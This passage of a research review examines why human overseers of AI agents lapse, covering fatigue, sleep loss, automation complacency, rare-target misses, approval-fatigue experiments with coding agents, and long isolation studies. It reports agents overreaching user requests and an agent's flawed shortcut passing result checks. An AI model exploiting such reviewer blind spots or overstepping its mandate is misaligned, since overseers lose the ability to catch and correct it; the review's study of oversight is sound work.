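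Both comparisons showed little effect. The morning nurses rated calls as 0.05 standard deviations more urgent, with a plausible range from zero to 0.10. Their odds of choosing their usual rating were 7% higher, with a plausible range from 6% lower to 20% higher. Before a break, both differences were slightly opposite to what the theory predicts.

Andersson and colleagues report that all four tests favoured "no effect" over decision fatigue by more than 22 to 1. I think those odds overstate the evidence, because the rival hypothesis included enormous effects, so any result near zero counts heavily against it. If the rival hypothesis had instead been effects of about 0.2 standard deviations, the afternoon result for urgency would be roughly neutral. The ranges are a better guide. They are compatible with a small effect but exclude one of 0.2, the size the researchers had set out to detect.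 The researchers chose that size because it was half the effect in an earlier study of an orthopaedic clinic, where the share of patients sent for surgery fell from about 40% to 20% over a half-day.

A researcher could easily find decision fatigue in the same data by mistake. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m., 19.3% at around 6 p.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. Different people call at different times, and ordinary clinics are closed at night, so this rise could occur without fatigue. The same problem could affect the studies that *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (2026) cites, in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics and opioids later in the day.

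The Swedish study is also limited because it measured which ratings the nurses chose, not whether those ratings were right. Tired nurses could have made more mistakes in both directions without changing the average rating. The nurses also used software that guided them through each patient's symptoms, which may have prevented some errors.

Financial forecasts are easier to check for accuracy because companies eventually publish their earnings. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (2026), which covers 23 articles, includes a study of 605,835 forecasts in which analysts became less accurate as they issued more in a day. This is better evidence that judgment gets worse, although it would be less convincing if analysts left the hardest companies to forecast until last.

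### Short nights and misjudged impairment

The evidence on sleep is much clearer, partly because researchers can control how much people sleep. In a 2003 experiment, Van Dongen and colleagues assigned 48 healthy adults to four, six or eight hours in bed a night for two weeks, or to three days without sleep. The researchers repeatedly tested their attention, working memory and speed of mental work. In the attention test, participants pressed a button as soon as a signal appeared.

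People who spent four or six hours a night in bed performed worse as the days went by, and the four-hour group declined faster. After two weeks, their performance had fallen as far as that of people who had gone up to two nights without sleep. Many people with demanding jobs would consider six hours normal.

The volunteers did not seem to realise how impaired they were. Their sleepiness ratings rose after the first few short nights but only a little after that, while their performance kept falling. The ratings also did not differ clearly between the four-hour and six-hour groups.

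Other experiments have found a similar pattern in how people feel. *Total sleep time, sleep efficiency, and next day subjective sleepiness* describes several in which sleepiness jumped after the first short night and then rose modestly. In *Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes*, young men rated their sleepiness during a week of short nights. Their average rating rose from 3.2 beforehand to 4.7 on the fourth day and was still 4.7 on the seventh.

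After a week of short nights, an overseer may feel no worse than they did on the fourth day and conclude that they have adapted. If they decide when to stop by how tired they feel, they will stop too late, and they may sincerely report that they are fine. Since misses tend to go unnoticed, nothing else is likely to correct that impression.

Setting working hours in advance, or testing the overseer with planted harmful actions, would be safer than relying on the overseer's own sense of alertness. *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance* examines four possible predictors of performance. One is how alert people say they feel. The other three, which don't depend on the tired person's own opinion, are the time on their body clock, how long they have been awake, and how much sleep they have lost.

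Most of this research concerns attention and fairly simple mental tasks, so it applies more directly to monitoring than to deliberating. It does not show how a month of too little sleep would change someone's view of what is fair.

### Long shifts

Hospitals provide some evidence about more complicated work. In 2004, Landrigan and colleagues compared two schedules for junior doctors in intensive care, one with shifts of 24 hours or more and one without. The doctors made 36% more serious medical errors on the schedule with the long shifts. In 2005, Barger and colleagues reported that, among 2,737 junior doctors surveyed, the odds of a car crash were 2.3 times as high after an extended shift as after a shorter one.

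These results fit better with lost sleep than with the number of decisions. The Swedish nurses had made about 26 decisions by the end of a daytime shift, but most had presumably slept the night before. A doctor in the 24th hour of a shift may have barely slept and be working at a time when the body is normally asleep.

Shorter shifts do not always help, though. In a larger trial by Landrigan and colleagues, published in 2020, doctors in six children's intensive care units made more serious errors on the schedule without 24-hour shifts. They also had more patients each on that schedule, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for this. An organisation that shortens its overseers' shifts without hiring more overseers could easily increase each person's workload in the same way.

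### How much does rest repair?

The parole judges' approval rate recovered after a meal break, whatever had caused it to fall, but lost sleep takes longer to make up. *Caloric and Macronutrient Intake and Meal Timing Responses to Repeated Sleep Restriction* describes an experiment in which people spent three hours in bed for two nights and then had ten hours to recover. In the first round, their performance on the button-pressing test worsened, then returned nearly to normal after the long night.

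Age also seems to matter. According to *Changes in sleep architecture during recurrent cycles of sleep restriction*, young adults' sleep patterns returned to normal after one or two eight-hour nights, while adolescents had not fully recovered after a weekend. But normal sleep patterns don't guarantee normal judgment. The same paper reports that sleep patterns showed no significant cumulative change during Van Dongen's two weeks of short nights, even as the volunteers' performance steadily worsened.

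So ordinary tiredness probably won't build up over a career if an overseer sleeps enough every night. But if they are always slightly short of sleep, their judgment can keep getting worse while they feel about as tired as before. These experiments lasted only days or weeks, which is too short to show whether people who return to "nearly normal" after each recovery would still be nearly normal after many years.

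## What happens when people supervise a machine that is usually right?

A well-rested overseer can still do the job badly if they see little reason to check the machine. Psychologists distinguish two versions of this problem. Automation complacency is checking a machine less because it has usually been right. An overseer of the hospital agent becomes complacent if they stop opening the files it lists as updated. Automation bias is when a person tends to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. A biased overseer might open the file, see an impossible date of birth, and assume that the agent must be right. Forcing overseers to open every file would fix the complacency, but a biased overseer could still accept the errors they saw.

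### A predictable machine

In the 1980s, aviation researchers suspected that automated cockpits made pilots complacent but had little experimental evidence. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe what they believed was the first clean measurement of the effect in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*.

In one experiment, 24 adults used a simple flight simulator that ran three tasks at once. They did two themselves, using a joystick to keep a target centred and pumping fuel between tanks to keep the main ones at the right level. A computer handled the third, watching four gauges and correcting any that drifted out of range. Each ten-minute block contained 16 of these faults. When the computer caught one, a red light came on and the fault was fixed within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press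 a key. The researchers told participants that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

For one group, the computer was equally reliable in every block. It caught 14 of the 16 faults for half of these people and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For a second group, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The computer therefore left both groups about the same number of faults to find.

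The groups did about equally well in the first block. In all 11 later blocks, the people with the changeable computer caught significantly more of the faults it missed. After the fourth block they caught over 80%, while the rate for people with the steady computer stayed low. Both groups did equally well at the joystick and fuel tasks, so the people with the changeable computer had not simply shifted effort from those tasks to the gauges. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers turned the automation off. The people used to a steady computer improved but never caught up with the other group.

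It made no significant difference whether the steady computer missed two or seven faults per block. People seem to have relaxed because the computer's performance was predictable, even when it was poor. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form an early impression of a machine and don't revise it while nothing seems to change.

The published version, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), covers 40 people and adds a second experiment in which watching the gauges was the only task. In that experiment, complacency disappeared and people caught the computer's misses very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied.

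So complacency may come largely from competing demands. A developer who approves an agent's requests in the middle of other work is in much the same position as the busy people in the simulator. An overseer with no other duties would be less prone to complacency but more likely to get bored during a long watch.

### Why do people miss rare targets?

Even an overseer with one task and plenty of time may miss harmful actions because they are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In the experiment that started this line of research, Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets that appeared in either 50% or 1% of images. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the common targets and 30% of the rare ones.

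Missing rare targets in screening images is a different problem from the vigilance decrement because, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, the images stay in view, so people usually had time to find the targets they missed.

People miss rare targets partly because they stop looking sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how, as targets become rarer, people look at fewer objects in each image and answer "nothing there" more quickly. They also need stronger evidence before they report a target. Sometimes the mistake is a motor error. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people can get so used to pressing the "absent" button that they press it too early.

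The effect also appears in trained people, including radiologists and airport screeners, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, possibly because the lesions were fairly easy to find.

A break would do little about the low-prevalence effect, because the cause is how rarely the target appears. A new overseer would have the same trouble as soon as they learned how rare harm was. The effect lowers performance from the start, whereas fatigue lowers it over time.

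### One harmful request every five days

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and a reviewer sees 200 requests a day. A harmful request then arrives about once every five working days, and 82% of days have none. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time and would make no mistakes in more than a third of working weeks.

Reviewers would rarely hear about their mistakes. If someone traces the damage back to the approval in one case out of ten, a reviewer learns of an error about once every ten weeks, or once in every 10,000 approvals.

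A careful reviewer gets more feedback, but nearly all of it is discouraging. With a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion, they would refuse about 32 harmless requests a day and one harmful request every six days. About one refusal in 190 would be justified, and the people waiting for the agent to finish would probably complain about the rest.

Skimming also saves a lot of time. Suppose careful reading takes a minute per request and catches 90% of the harmful ones, while skimming takes five seconds and catches 20%. The careful reader spends three hours and 20 minutes a day, and the skimmer about 17 minutes. The careful reader works about 22 extra hours for each additional harmful request caught.

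If that request would have wiped a patient's records, catching it may be worth 22 hours of the reviewer's time. But somebody else gets the benefit, so skimming can seem sensible to the reviewer even when it is a bad policy for the hospital.

### Approving what AI agents do

Developers use the term "approval fatigue" for when people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic used it in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Its coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked before it ran a command or changed a file, which could mean dozens or hundreds of requests a day.

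Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This rate alone doesn't show that they review carelessly, because if one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. It is more informative that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work. They are evidently willing to object when they have read something, although a plan also gives people more to disagree about than a single command does.

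Many users have stopped most of the requests from appearing. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks turned off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users grant more autonomy. This could reflect complacency or well-founded trust, and usage data alone can't show which.

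*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request left out information the user needed, such as what a command would do to their files. Fatigue doesn't explain those 31, because even an alert reviewer has a low d′ when they can't see what a command will do.

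Three experiments in 2026 tested reviewers directly. The largest was Anthropic's, with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

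Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making that check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a practice environment with nothing to lose, and developers guarding their own files might do better. Low stakes don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, since the stakes stayed the same throughout. But Anthropic does not say whether it randomized how late the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who read least.

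Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people outside the software industry as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action let through 40% of these seven. Excluding a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved and many people would probably welcome, they let through 32%.

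Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not detect. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. People fixed 28 of 71 such defects.

| Experiment | How common were bad actions? | Share stopped or fixed |
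|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One dangerous command per session | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Hidden defects in two of six tasks | 39% |
| Yan, people approving every action | Seven of 18 actions | 60% |

People did better where bad actions were more common, as the low-prevalence effect would predict. The tasks differ so much that this could easily be a coincidence.

In the programming study, people who missed a defect rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of 43 cases (79%). Like the volunteers who slept too little, they usually had no sense that anything was wrong. But people who fixed one hidden defect and missed another said they had checked more thoroughly on the task where they succeeded, by an average of almost one point out of five. An organisation that wants warning of a lapse might therefore learn more by asking reviewers how thoroughly they checked than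 how sure they are.

### Right answers from wrong methods

A machine's good record may also include errors that nobody caught. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used a single fly to represent the whole group instead of calculating an average for each fly and then averaging those figures. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. If they had checked only the result, they would have counted it as another success and had more reason to trust the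 agent next time.

Another task was to label the moments when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB, another programming language the laboratory's data might pass through, numbers it 1. An agent that overlooks this attaches every label to the wrong frame of the video. The program still runs without errors, and the graph looks plausible.

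Checking the whole process can take longer than the task is worth. Passi and Singh mention a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, about 7,200 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The laboratory's lead researcher instead checked on a graph whether the fly's left and right legs alternated. This quicker test catches some serious mistakes immediately, but it would miss an error that put every label one frame out, because the legs would still alternate.

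These cases come from one laboratory, so they show how an error can go unnoticed but not how often that happens. They also show how much the check depended on a person who knew how flies walk.

### Does relying on AI erode skill?

The programming experiment had a similar result. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Good oversight seems to depend more on skill at the underlying work than on practice at supervising.

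Automation can take away the practice that maintains this skill. Mitchell and colleagues trace the worry to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described it in 1983 as an irony of automation. As machines do more of a job, the people who must step in when the machines fail become less able to do the job themselves.

The best-known recent evidence comes from bowel examinations. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to help doctors spot polyps. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used the tool. The researchers compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

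Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the clinics had the tool and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The drop was six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study compared two periods, so something other than the tool may have changed between them. Workload is one candidate, since the clinics carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with the tool. The study also involved only 19 doctors, all very experienced.

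"Complacency" may also be a better word than "deskilling" for what happened. Three months seems a short time for an expert to forget how to recognise an adenoma. The doctors may have grown used to a tool that pointed out polyps, and searched less hard on the days without it. Complacency might wear off within weeks of giving up the tool, whereas lost skill would take longer to rebuild. The study did not follow doctors who stopped using the tool, so its results can't show which occurred.

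Short periods of automation seem to do little harm to people's ability to do a task by hand. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people alternate between ten minutes of doing a task by hand and ten minutes of letting the computer do it. The participants' manual performance did not suffer, even after four rounds, though little skill would be expected to fade in ten minutes.

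### Would fewer reviews help?

Technology companies increasingly want to ask people to review fewer machine actions. Microsoft has argued that only actions with a high impact or an uncertain outcome should go to a human reviewer, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argues that people who must approve actions over and over start well but soon do a poor job. He compares them to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but miss a real emergency after weeks of false ones. Amazon's alternative is to restrict what AI agents can do and to hold whoever deployed an agent responsible for the results.

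Amazon builds and sells AI agents, which are worth less to customers if they keep stopping for permission. Brandwine's argument also rests on experience and analogy, not on measurements of reviewers. Holding people responsible after the event may encourage them to deploy agents more carefully, but it doesn't undo damage such as a deleted file.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget and simulates how best to spend it. In the simulation, the reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first C reviews. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching one is

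r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With C = 25, the reviewer is down to 20% by the 65th review. Software scored 125 deliberately difficult actions for risk and sent the riskier ones to the reviewer. When it sent everything, 57% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it sent the riskiest 64%. Sending everything was less safe because routine requests used up attention the reviewer needed for dangerous ones.

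Turan says clearly that this result follows from an assumed fatigue curve, not from data on people. Real reviewers differ a great deal. Suppose software ranks the 200 daily requests in the earlier example, and the riskiest 50 include 80% of the harmful ones. Reading all 200 is then better only if the reviewer's average hit rate over the full 200 is more than 80% of what it would be over the 50. The English mammogram experts would probably stay above that threshold, since their detection fell by perhaps 8% by the end of 200 cases. Anthropic's testers would fall far below it if the decline in their refusals was real.

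So the case for fewer reviews looks strong for quick approvals in the middle of other work, but much weaker for experts who only review requests. Fewer reviews also leave most of the rarity problem unsolved. With 50 requests selected for review, harmful ones would still make up only about one in 310. About once every 25 working days, a harmful request would go through without anyone seeing it.

Yan's experiment directly tested better-chosen reviews. For a second group, an AI model handled eight actions automatically and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. People in this group approved 46% of those seven, slightly more than the 40% in the group that reviewed all 18 actions. Choosing the requests this way spared people some work but didn't make them stricter.

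A third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked to approve each action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed those decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan added people to this group late in the study, so the comparison was not fully randomized.

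### Planted tests and rotation

If people miss harmful requests because they are rare, an employer could plant harmless imitations so that reviewers see such requests more often. Ten a day would raise the proportion in the example from one in 1,000 to about one in 20. The employer could also use a month's 200 imitations to estimate the reviewer's hit rate, to within about five percentage points if the rate were 84%.

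The evidence that planted tests improve detection is mixed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done worked. This also raised false alarms, so people had probably become more willing to report targets without getting better at seeing them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, from 2026, reports a benefit from planted trials. But in a test based on breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted trials did no better than having a second person read the images.

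In AI oversight, being more tolerant of false alarms may help a reviewer who has approved nearly everything for months, but the effect may need constant renewal. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people and the tasks varied in difficulty, so the true drop could be much smaller. Still, the result suggests that the caution people feel after a visible failure can fade very quickly.

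Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation to protect attention, along with measures to preserve skill, but they offer these as proposals, not tested remedies for AI oversight. Rotation might mean replacing reviewers regularly or having each reviewer go back to doing the work by hand. A replacement reviewer would arrive rested but would still see only one harmful request in 1,000.

Returning to manual work has better support. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats it as well established that people monitor a machine better if they take back control from time to time. Manual work should also preserve the reviewer's skill through practice. But for as long as an employer wants people who can check the agent, it must keep giving them work that the agent could do faster.

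## What do months of isolation and confinement do to the mind?

An overseer who had to stay at a post for years might live with the same few people, or alone, whereas the nurses, programmers and mammogram experts in earlier sections could go home after work. The nearest evidence comes from studies of small crews that space agencies have shut in mock spacecraft and habitats for more than a year, and of people who spend the winter at Antarctic research stations. Their attention has mostly stayed steady. Their sleep and mood have varied a great deal from person to person, and hardly anyone has tested their judgment.

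### Mars-500

From June 2010 to November 2011, six men lived for 520 days in a sealed mock spaceship in Moscow. The Russian Academy of Sciences ran the simulation, Mars-500. The men, all engineers or doctors aged 27 to 38, had trained together. They worked five days a week on maintenance, experiments and simulated emergencies. Messages to mission control took up to 12 minutes to arrive. Halfway through, three of the men simulated a landing and walked on an imitation Martian surface.

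In *Mars 520-d mission simulation reveals protracted crew hypokinesis*, Basner, Dinges and colleagues tracked the men's sleep and alertness. Each man wore a wrist device that recorded movement and light every minute, and software classified each minute as sleep, rest or activity. One day a week, the men took a three-minute reaction test in the morning and again in the evening. A counter appeared on a screen at random intervals of two to five seconds, and they pressed the space bar as fast as they could. Responses slower than 355 milliseconds counted as lapses, and those faster than 130 milliseconds as false starts. In *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014) analysed weekly questionnaires the men filled in about mood, depression and conflicts.

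The crew gradually became less active. In the last quarter of the mission, they slept about 35 minutes more a day than in the first and spent over an hour less awake and active. But in the second half, they responded faster on average on a test of attention, and their lapses, already rare, became rarer. Practice makes little difference to results on this test, so Basner and colleagues think the extra sleep probably helped.

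The averages hide large differences between the men, whom the researchers identified only by letter.

| Man | Sleep | Mood and conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| A | Slept at night and took increasingly long daytime naps | Reported no symptoms of depression |
| B | Lived on a 25-hour cycle | Reported no symptoms of depression |
| C | No change | Reported no symptoms of depression |
| D | No change | Among the lowest ratings for stress and tiredness |
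| E | Kept a 24-hour cycle | Reported symptoms of depression in 93% of weeks, and 51% of all conflicts |
| F | Worsening insomnia | Highest ratings for stress and tiredness, and 34% of all conflicts |

F was the only crew member who was clearly impaired on the reaction test. He produced 64% of the crew's lapses and 48% of its false starts, when an equal share would have been 17%. His wrist device recorded 6.5 hours of sleep a day, but these devices overestimate sleep by about 26 minutes on average, so he probably slept closer to six hours. That is near the range that steadily impaired volunteers in the sleep laboratory. Unlike many of those volunteers, F seems to have known that something was wrong. He rated himself the most tired and most often said that the test was difficult, but he also saw his results after every test, which most overseers don't.

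B's days averaged 24.98 hours, so his bedtime moved around the clock about every 25 days, and he lived through roughly 500 of his own days during the 520-day mission. He still came to breakfast every morning. A and B did well on the reaction test, but for 20% of the mission one or both of them were asleep while the others were awake, or awake while the others were asleep. Two overseers with such mismatched schedules would often be unable to consult each other.

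E's symptoms were usually slight, but they reached the level of mild depression in seven of the 74 weeks and moderate depression in one. Others may also have felt low but been less willing to report it, since E scored lowest on a test, given before the mission, of how much people exaggerate their good qualities. A, B and C ticked none of the 20 symptoms of depression in any week. But the list included changes in sleep patterns, and A and B's sleep had changed a great deal, so their answers are doubtful.

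Most of these problems appeared early and then persisted. More than half of the variation in the men's ratings came from stable differences between them, and Basner and colleagues suggest that a much shorter trial might reveal who is likely to struggle. An organisation filling a long oversight post could use such a trial to screen out someone like F. It would have less reason to assume that someone like D, who was fine for 17 months, would stay fine for many years.

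Preparation may also have helped. In an earlier simulation at the same Moscow institute, the crews did not know each other or train together beforehand. One person left on day 63, probably because of a conflict at a New Year's celebration.

### NASA's year-long missions

NASA has run two similar missions in Houston, called CHAPEA (Crew Health and Performance Exploration Analog). Each confined four people for 378 days. The first ran from 2023 to 2024. The second ran from 19 October 2025 to 31 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Crew from NASA's simulated Mars mission emerges after 378 days in isolation* (2026).

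The second crew lived in a 3D-printed habitat of 158 square metres, where they grew crops and went on simulated Mars walks. They had no windows and no real-time calls with family or friends, as Loggins (2026) describes in *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars*. A message from Mars can take up to 23 minutes to reach Earth. Kluger (2026) reports in *Astronauts Just Finished a Year-Long Mars Habitat Simulation* that the crew's commander avoided emojis because their file size would add to the delay.

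NASA planned two weeks of evaluations and debriefings for the crew after they came out. So far, the mission mainly shows that another four carefully prepared people could complete a year of confinement. The evaluations may help to show how well they were thinking by the end.

### Antarctic winters

People who spend the winter in Antarctica face real danger as well as isolation, since nobody can evacuate them for months. In two studies, researchers scanned their brains before and after their stay.

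The first study followed nine people who spent 14 months at the German station Neumayer III, with nine of those months cut off from the outside world. Afterwards, their dentate gyrus, a part of the brain involved in memory and spatial thinking, was smaller than in a comparison group, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How Extreme Environmental Conditions Affect the Human Brain* (2019). Only eight of the nine had scans, according to *the limbic*. *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain*, a 2026 review, puts the average loss at 7.2%.

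The expedition also affected spatial ability and selective attention (ignoring irrelevant information). People normally improve on such tests with repetition, but expedition members who had lost more volume in the dentate gyrus improved less. Part of the evidence for harm is therefore a smaller improvement than expected.

The second, larger study, *Transient gray matter decline during antarctic isolation* (Roalf, Basner and colleagues, 2025), examined 25 people from two crews who spent an average of 12.7 months at Concordia, a French-Italian station high on the Antarctic plateau. Some areas of their brains were smaller immediately after the winter, but most of the changes had reversed six months after they left, as Horvath (2025) reports in *Measuring the impact of loneliness and social isolation on our brains*. People who slept better lost less volume. Better sleep may have protected them,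 or a less stressful winter may have both improved their sleep and reduced the loss.

The recovery is reassuring for people who go home, but it happened after they had left, so it doesn't show what would happen to someone who stayed. The loss almost certainly slows down or stops at some point, because a dentate gyrus that kept shrinking by 7.2% of its original size every 14 months would be gone after about 16 years. Nobody has kept people in these conditions long enough to find out when.

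A smaller brain region does not necessarily mean worse thinking, either, and other Antarctic studies have found no decline on mental tests. *Extreme Environment Effects on Cognitive Functions* detected no decline in performance during a high-altitude winter, although the researchers had expected one. The study had no measurements from before the expedition and no comparison group. In *Exercise in Isolation*, scores on simple spatial and arithmetic tests rose by about 32% during the stay, probably because people were still learning the tasks.

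An improvement of that size can hide some harm. Suppose practice alone would have raised scores by 40% and isolation lowered them by 5%. Scores would still rise by 33%, since 1.40 × 0.95 = 1.33. To detect the loss, researchers would need to compare these results with those of similar people who took the same tests on the same schedule at home.

### A year on the space station

NASA's Twins Study compared only two people. Scott Kelly spent 340 days on the International Space Station while his identical twin, Mark, stayed on Earth. Both took ten computerised tests of skills such as attention, memory and recognising emotions.

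Scott's alertness and spatial orientation stayed largely stable in orbit, but he became slower and less accurate after he returned, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Astronaut Behavioral Health*. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the decline lingered over the next six months. Readjusting to gravity and a demanding schedule are likely explanations. If so, the end of a long isolated posting may be a bad time to ask someone to make important decisions.

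The test that comes closest to judgment measures how people make decisions involving risk. *The Effects of Long Duration Spaceflight on Sensorimotor Control and Cognition* reports that Scott took more risks on it throughout the flight. Someone can become more willing to take risks while staying just as alert, much as an overseer's criterion can shift while their sensitivity stays the same. But Scott was only one man, and the change could have come from weightlessness, growing used to the test, or chance.

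Studies of ordinary six-month missions have found only small changes. In *Cognitive performance in ISS astronauts on 6-month low earth orbit missions*, astronauts were about 0.3 standard deviations slower early in flight than before it. Their accuracy declined slightly over time, but the differences between stages of the mission were negligible.

Small changes on these tests don't rule out larger ones elsewhere. Astronauts sometimes complain of "space fog" even when their scores look normal. In *Future research directions to identify risks and mitigation strategies*, a group of NASA and European Space Agency experts suggests several reasons for this mismatch, including practice, small samples and tests that cover too few abilities. Highly motivated astronauts may also be able to overcome an impairment through extra effort for as long as a test lasts. That would be fairly easy in the three-minute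 reaction test that the Mars-500 crew took, and much harder over a whole shift of approving requests.

### Is there a third-quarter slump?

Many people who study isolated crews expect morale to sink just after the halfway point, a pattern Bechtel and Berning called the third-quarter phenomenon. *Biobehavioral and psychosocial stress changes during three 8–12 month spaceflight analog missions* explains the theory that morale sinks because the novelty has worn off but the end is still far away, and that it recovers in the final quarter as the end approaches.

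The evidence for the slump is weak. Basner and colleagues looked for it in Mars-500 and found it in none of their psychological or behavioural measures. Symptoms of depression were slightly more common in the second half of the mission, but E accounted for most of the increase. *What We Know About Team Dynamics for Long-Distance Space Missions*, a systematic review, found that three of seven teams reported more negative feelings in the third quarter. If moods varied at random, about half of all teams would feel worse in the third quarter than in the second, so three of seven is weak evidence unless the changes were large.

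Researchers also apply the "third-quarter" label loosely. *Independent and joint trajectories of depression and anxiety symptoms* uses it for Chinese sailors on a long voyage, but depression and anxiety in most of these men rose during the first half and fell during the second, which is nearly the opposite of a third-quarter slump.

Some people may become withdrawn at this stage without becoming unhappy. *Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica* describes people whose positive feelings and efforts to cope declined during the winter while their negative feelings stayed the same. The researchers suggest that this "hibernation" may be a healthy way to get through a hard season. It might suit an overseer less well, because someone conserving effort may not question an AI agent's requests.

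Morale may depend on the fraction of the task completed or on the time that has passed, and the difference matters for very long oversight. The team review also reports that in both teams studied for more than a year, mood worsened about one year in. In a 520-day mission, day 365 falls in the third quarter, so both explanations predict a slump at the same time. If the fraction matters, a person facing 1,000 years would reach the third quarter in year 500, and a person with no end date would never reach it. If elapsed time matters, both people's moods could worsen after a year. Researchers could test the two explanations by confining similar crews for one year and for two, and telling each crew the length in advance.

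### Alone in a cell or a cave

A crew member usually knows what time it is and, unlike a prisoner in solitary confinement, has company and has chosen to be there. Ellen Ellis, the medical officer on the second CHAPEA mission, described herself and her crewmates as living "in captivity of our own free will".

The United Nations defines solitary confinement as at least 22 hours a day without meaningful human contact, and calls it prolonged after 15 days. In 1983 the psychiatrist Stuart Grassian described 14 prisoners held this way in Massachusetts, many of whom reported distorted perceptions, panic and difficulty concentrating. The prisoners were suing over their conditions, so they had reason to emphasise the harm. Maureen O'Keefe and colleagues later followed prisoners in Colorado for a year and found no general decline among those in solitary, compared with other prisoners. Critics objected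 that the study relied heavily on questionnaires and that the groups had not stayed properly separate.

Even a clear result from prisons would be hard to apply to overseers. Prisoners may be ill before they enter solitary, often have little to do, and may fear or resent the people in charge. Prison studies can't easily separate the effects of loneliness from those of punishment.

Volunteers in caves are not coerced, but they often lose track of time. In 1962 the French geologist Michel Siffre spent about two months alone underground without a clock, and at the end he thought the date was 25 days earlier than it was. The Spanish climber Beatriz Flamini came out in 2023 after 500 days, with one short interruption, and guessed that 160 to 170 days had passed. An overseer who scheduled a monthly check by a sense of time like Flamini's would do it about every three months.

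The body's clock can also drift without daylight. Its cycle averages about 24.2 hours, but Basner and colleagues note that people in older isolation experiments often settled into days of about 25 hours, as B did. B had clocks and five companions, so these aren't always enough to keep someone on a 24-hour day.

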